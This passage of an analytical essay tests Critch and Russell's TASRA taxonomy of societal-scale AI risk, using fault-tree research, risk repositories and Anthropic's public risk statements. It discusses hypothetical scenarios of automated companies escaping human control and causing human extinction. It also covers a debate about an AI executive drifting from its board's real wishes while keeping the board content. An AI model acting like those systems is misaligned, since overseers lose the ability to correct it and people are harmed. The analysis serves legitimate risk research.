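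Tay's classification depends mostly on who counts as its creator. If it was Microsoft, Tay was Type 3. If it was whoever made Tay harmful, it was the users, who certainly meant to cause trouble. But they were hardly a unified group, so the case would stop at the first question and become Type 1, which Critch and Russell didn't suggest. It would reach Type 5 only if a few organized users were mainly to blame, and even then "criminal" would be a strong word for them. We can settle the question from the definition once we know how organized the users were.

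### What counts as expecting a risk

Type 4 is for creators who expected a substantial risk but didn't intend any harm. The company in Critch and Russell's story deserves the label "willful indifference". Some of its employees complain that it does too little to check whether the product benefits its users, but it never seems convenient to change a profitable strategy. A real developer could give the same answers to the tree's questions and behave quite differently.

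In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the risks of AI "serious" and included losing control of AI systems among them. He said Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing such risks. He defended building AI anyway as a "middle way" between recklessness and leaving it to authoritarian powers. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

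The company has given investors similar warnings. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing to sell shares that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The filing alone would be weak evidence of what anyone expects, because companies have to disclose potential risks when they sell shares. Amodei's essay is better evidence, since nobody required him to write it.

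Suppose one of Anthropic's models harmed a whole society. TASRA's tree would classify this as Type 4, willful indifference, because a unified group built the model, expected a major impact and a substantial risk, and didn't intend harm. A company can take a terrible risk while caring a lot about the outcome, though. A critic might still accept the label. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes one who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", but gambling is a different fault from indifference.

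A stricter definition of "expect" doesn't solve this. According to City AM, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If expecting a substantial risk means thinking that harm is more likely than not, the answer for a developer who puts the risk at, say, 15% is "no", and the case becomes Type 3, "worse than expected". This would group a developer who had warned of the outcome with developers who had no idea it could happen. Critch and Russell's diagram is also ambiguous, because it asks whether the creators expect a substantial *risk* but labels the "yes" branch "harm anticipated". Someone who sees a 15% chance of disaster can expect the risk without anticipating the harm.

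It also matters which system the question is about. Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and his concern was superintelligence built with the help of AI, so his answer would be "no" for today's model and perhaps "yes" for a later one. The answer may also depend on whether the estimate accounts for safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI.

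A workable definition might be the estimate the company's leaders make at deployment for that particular system with its safeguards in place. This would make the question much easier to answer, provided someone also chose a threshold for "substantial". But leaders who took every precaution, saw a remaining 10% chance of catastrophe, and went ahead would probably still end up in Type 4.

The tree needs another question here, such as whether the creators took reasonable precautions. It would divide Type 4 into developers who ignored the risk and developers who accepted it, and the tree would remain exhaustive. The two groups need different remedies, because audits can expose a company that ignores the risk but would do less about one that announces it. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies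 kept going, City AM reported. If he is right, rules that bind all the competitors would probably help more than audits.

### Foreseeing harm and intending it

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) discusses someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends the explosion, because the fraud depends on it. Direct intent covers only what a person wants as an end or as a means. Suppose he also knows that the crew will die. Their deaths do nothing for his plan, but English courts can still find that he intended them because he foresaw them as virtually certain, which lawyers call oblique intent.

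TASRA needs the narrower sense of intent, in which someone intends harm only if they want it as an end or a means. Type 4 is supposed to include companies that knowingly allow pollution or mental illness as a side effect of making money. If oblique intent counted, a company that was certain its product would make people ill would have intended the harm, and would belong in Type 5 alongside terrorists.

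The 2025 taxonomy arguably needs the wider sense. In its story about AI, which is meant to illustrate intentional omnicide, the systems kill the last humans by harvesting all organic life for building materials and fuel. They want the materials, and the deaths are a certain consequence. One could argue that they didn't intend these deaths on the narrow definition. The wide definition counts the deaths as intended, but it also counts those caused by an AI that used up the oxygen knowing this would kill us. Anyone who uses both trees has to define "intend" separately for each.

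An AI may offer better evidence of intent than a person does, because people can at least potentially examine an algorithm's inner workings, as *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* points out. The paper also requires commitment before a plan counts as an intention, so an AI that merely works out how it could kill everyone, perhaps because a safety researcher asked, does not yet intend to do it.

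TASRA has one more problem with intent, which no definition can fix. Suppose a man writes a malicious program to torment his neighbor, expects nobody else to notice, and the program spreads around the world. Because he didn't expect a major impact on society, the case is classified as Type 2 before the question about intent comes up. The remedy would be professional standards for developers, which probably wouldn't deter him. Asking about intent directly after the question about a unified group would put the case in Type 5 and leave Types 2 to 4 for creators who meant no harm.

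## Whether the trees are complete, and whether they are useful

Better definitions can settle which leaf a case belongs in, but not what cases to expect. Logic can guarantee that a tree has a leaf for something nobody has thought of, as with the cows on the railway line. People still need knowledge of the world to find out whether they have overlooked an important way for AI to cause a catastrophe.

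Suppose that, before DDT came into use, a regulator had divided the harms from pesticides into those the manufacturer expected and those it didn't, two leaves that cover every possible harm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that DDT was in widespread use before scientists had even considered its side effects. The second leaf would have covered that damage, but it wouldn't have helped the regulator foresee it.

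TASRA usually puts a danger that nobody has thought of in one of its first three types. If no unified group made the technology, the danger is Type 1. If one group did, it can't have expected the harm, so the danger is usually Type 2 or 3. Type 1, which Critch and Russell call a hedge, is therefore only one of the types that can include unknown dangers.

### What people forget when a branch is missing

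A catch-all category could still be a useful warning if people kept in mind how much it might contain. The same three researchers, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, had tested whether they do in an earlier paper, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). They showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting trouble and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

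Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities, which was why there was an "other" category. Both versions were therefore exhaustive. If people had noticed what was missing, they would have raised "other" by the whole share that the first group gave to the missing branches. Slovic and colleagues report what they did instead:

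| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "other". The rest went to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

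The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved 16%. The comparison is rough, though, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. Even the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

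The result held in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This second finding is probably more worrying for anyone classifying catastrophes.

Later researchers have mostly argued about what causes the bias. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: availability (people don't think of causes that nobody mentions), ambiguity and credibility. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes another, that people start by giving every category an equal share and then don't adjust enough. In its five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

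Some recent evidence supports the idea that the choice of categories affects people's estimates. According to Peer Community In, a peer-review organization, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several 2003 experiments on this idea, using 603 American participants. The experiments weren't about fault trees. Ding and Feldman considered the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records the result as mixed.

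If the equal-shares explanation is right, someone using TASRA to estimate probabilities will start by giving each type about 17%. Weaponization has two types, one for criminals and one for states, so it starts with 33%. If Critch and Russell had combined them into one type, weaponization would start with 20%, though the actual risk would not have changed. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same effect with the car, where a branch seemed more important when they split it in two.

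It is a guess that the results about cars apply to AI. Type 1 also has the advantage over "all other problems" of a descriptive name and two detailed stories. If the experiments are any guide, the stories do more than the logic to remind readers what Type 1 might include.

### Failures that cross branches

Analysts who divide a system into parts can also miss how the parts affect each other. Slovic and colleagues write that experts sometimes fail to see how a technology works as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical control cables ran too close together.

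Overlooking a shared cause of failure can make the calculated risk far too low. The one-in-a-million figure for the plant with two generators and a battery is correct only if they fail independently. If a fire or flood disables all three on one day in ten thousand, the real figure is about a hundred times higher. The analyst can add the fire or flood to the tree only after thinking of it.

TASRA's first question at least directs attention to harms that come from many systems at once, such as the flash crash. It doesn't help anyone work out which systems will interact badly, because that requires studying the systems.

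Experts are also slow to notice gradual harm. People knew that coal mining killed miners long before they discovered what acid rain did to ecosystems. Some of the most serious Type 1 cases would combine both difficulties, with many systems interacting and the harm building up slowly.

### Counting the risks that people name

Most published classifications of AI risk hardly mention interactions between AI systems. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks, or about five of them. (The welfare of AI systems did even worse, at 3%.)

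They also classified the risks by cause, asking whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They could code 86% of the risks this way. On the question of who was responsible, 21% of the coded risks went into an "Other" category. Some of these come from the interaction between people and AI, and for others the cause was unclear in the original document.

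"Other" includes both risks that have no single cause and risks whose descriptions leave the cause unclear, so we can't conclude that a fifth of AI risks have no single cause. TASRA's Type 1 separates the two better, because a case belongs there only if no unified group is primarily accountable, however badly someone has described it.

A tree can also be exhaustive while mentioning few topics. The repository has a second classification, which sorts risks by the area in which the harm occurs, using seven broad domains such as misinformation and privacy. One could score a framework by how many of these domains it mentions. A tree that divided all harms into "intended" and "unintended" would score zero and still cover everything. A framework could mention all seven domains and have no place for the next danger someone discovers.

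The count still measures something that matters to readers. Slattery and colleagues observe that many classifications cover more by letting their categories overlap, and others stay short by leaving risks out. Critch's trees are short and cover every risk, so their leaves have to be very broad. Type 1 includes both an algorithm that stops innocent people from getting jobs and an automated economy that uses up the world's oxygen. A hiring regulator would find the first under "unfair discrimination" in the repository, but would have no particular reason to look under "diffusion of responsibility", the name of Type 1.

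### Where the production web came from

The automated economy is the most important test of whether the trees reveal new risks, because Critch and Russell say their taxonomy "surfaces" risks from unexpected interactions among many AI systems. Their main example is the story "The Production Web".

In the story, competing companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and other software soon replaces the engineers. Companies that keep their human staff can't match the prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them automate or go out of business. Eventually a group of companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need and no longer depend on people as workers or customers.

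For a long time everyone benefits. Goods get cheaper, and people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. By the time it is clear that the companies aren't looking after human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and must then protect the trees. At best, humanity turns the companies off and suffers decades of economic hardship, and at worst it dies out.

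Critch had told this story two years before TASRA, in a 2021 forum post called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful parties are involved rather than one. Critch credited earlier writers with similar ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander had written in 2016 about an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops serving human values. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger described such an economy as a product of market forces rather than of any agent's plan. Critch also noted that one version of his story strongly resembles *Autofac*, a short story by Philip K. Dick.

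He also credited ARCHES, but for its discussion of unemployment caused by automation, which he called "a slippery slope toward automation-driven extinction". That discussion is in the paper's incomplete second tier. The exhaustive first tier does have a leaf for uncoordinated development, and Critch may have thought of the production web by wondering what might go there. But judging by the people he credits, he probably got the idea mostly from reading about economics and competition.

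The general idea behind Type 1 also predates TASRA. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already written about "structural" risks, which arise from the relationships among the people or groups involved, and Critch and Russell cite them in the first sentence of their section on Type 1. So there is little evidence that Critch and Russell discovered this risk by building the tree. But the tree gave it a prominent place, which is still somewhat useful because so few frameworks cover interactions among AI systems.

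### Would well-behaved companies end up here?

A prominent place in a tree is of little use if the danger isn't real, or is really a different one. Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, argued with Critch at length about the 2021 version of the story. He didn't see why the companies would go wrong if each one's AI was doing what its owners wanted.

He argued that competition may force companies to produce as efficiently as possible, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. An AI that served its shareholders would know that they needed food and oxygen. If these ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Well before that, an honest AI chief executive would have explained to the board what was happening.

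Critch replied that the board would have told it not to. In his version, the AI starts out checking its decisions with the board, but the board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that it will then serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree on a deal.

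Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks small departures can add up. Something that goes right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly go wrong at least once in a million attempts. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, and he thinks the purpose of alignment research is to prevent this.

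They disagreed partly about the word "aligned" and partly about how much it would cost a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought it would cost very little, and gave the example of an investor who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, he said, the investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. That may be too pessimistic, because if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third.

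Critch thought that ruthless companies would have an advantage early on, and that more humane competitors would copy them to keep up. Christiano asked where the advantage came from. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals, for instance, would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but companies that still cared about their shareholders could make the same agreement, so it doesn't explain why companies that didn't care would win.

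Christiano seems to be right on this point, but the story could still happen, because people often fail to make small sacrifices when each would rather someone else made them. Critch and Russell point to the oil industry, which humans built and now find very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

Another critic thought that governments would step in. The critic argued that the United States and China regulate companies, and sometimes go to war, for much weaker reasons than the survival of humanity. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was going to die, including the leaders, a handful of governments would have the motive and the power to stop it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans went extinct, and at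 most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

The practical disagreement was about where new researchers should work. Critch said that companies would try hard anyway to make AI do what they wanted, so another researcher could do more good by working on how companies and countries reach agreements. Christiano thought the easiest way to make progress was still to get each AI system to do what its user wanted.

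TASRA's version of the story changes the companies' objective, which Christiano had questioned. In the 2021 version, each company was loosely "maximizing production". In the 2023 version, the objective is a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes it easier to see where the goal came from. It also partly addresses Christiano's objection, since software that copies the habits of executives isn't necessarily serving the shareholders.

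### Who did it, and what kept it going

Critch's 2021 post offers a different way to divide up the causes of a disaster. One can explain the end of the production web story by listing the companies and AI systems that each played a part, or by saying that competitive pressure kept pushing people out of the economy and that it hardly mattered who took each step. Critch calls such a pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process". His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. People may swap places on the way, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

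To make the point, Critch told several versions of the story, all of which end in human extinction. In one version AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind.

The production web is another case where TASRA's first question needs to cover the use of a technology as well as its creation. Suppose one company had supplied all the management software, expecting it to have a big impact and do little harm. If the question covered only creation, the story would move to Type 3, and the main remedy would be software that learns what people want. But the customers would still be competing with each other in the same way.

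The fixed order of the questions causes trouble with another of Critch's stories, "Flash War". Two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. One could call this an accident, and more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But it also depended on the two countries threatening to annihilate each other, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call a structural risk. Critch says in his 2021 post that the two labels can apply to the same event and suggest different ways to prevent it.

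In TASRA, the war has to go into one leaf. It is Type 1 if neither country is primarily accountable, and probably Type 6, state weaponization, if the country with the faulty system is primarily accountable. The suggested remedy is oversight of how systems interact for Type 1, and AI that helps states negotiate for Type 6. Neither classification points directly to the faulty detector.

This affects the other half of Critch and Russell's test, whether a taxonomy points to helpful interventions. Type 1 does fairly well here. Critch and Russell's best argument for regulating algorithms is a comparison with lead in food. A consumer can't notice the small amount of lead in any one meal, but over time lead can damage the mental health of a whole population, so somebody other than the consumer has to check. The same reasoning applies to harms that no single company can see in its own records.

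The advice is very general, however. After the flash crash, people stepped in and reversed the damage. If a production web had taken over the supply of food and electricity, they might not get that chance, so the oversight would have to work in advance. Both cases are Type 1, and a regulator would need more information than the leaf provides to tell them apart.
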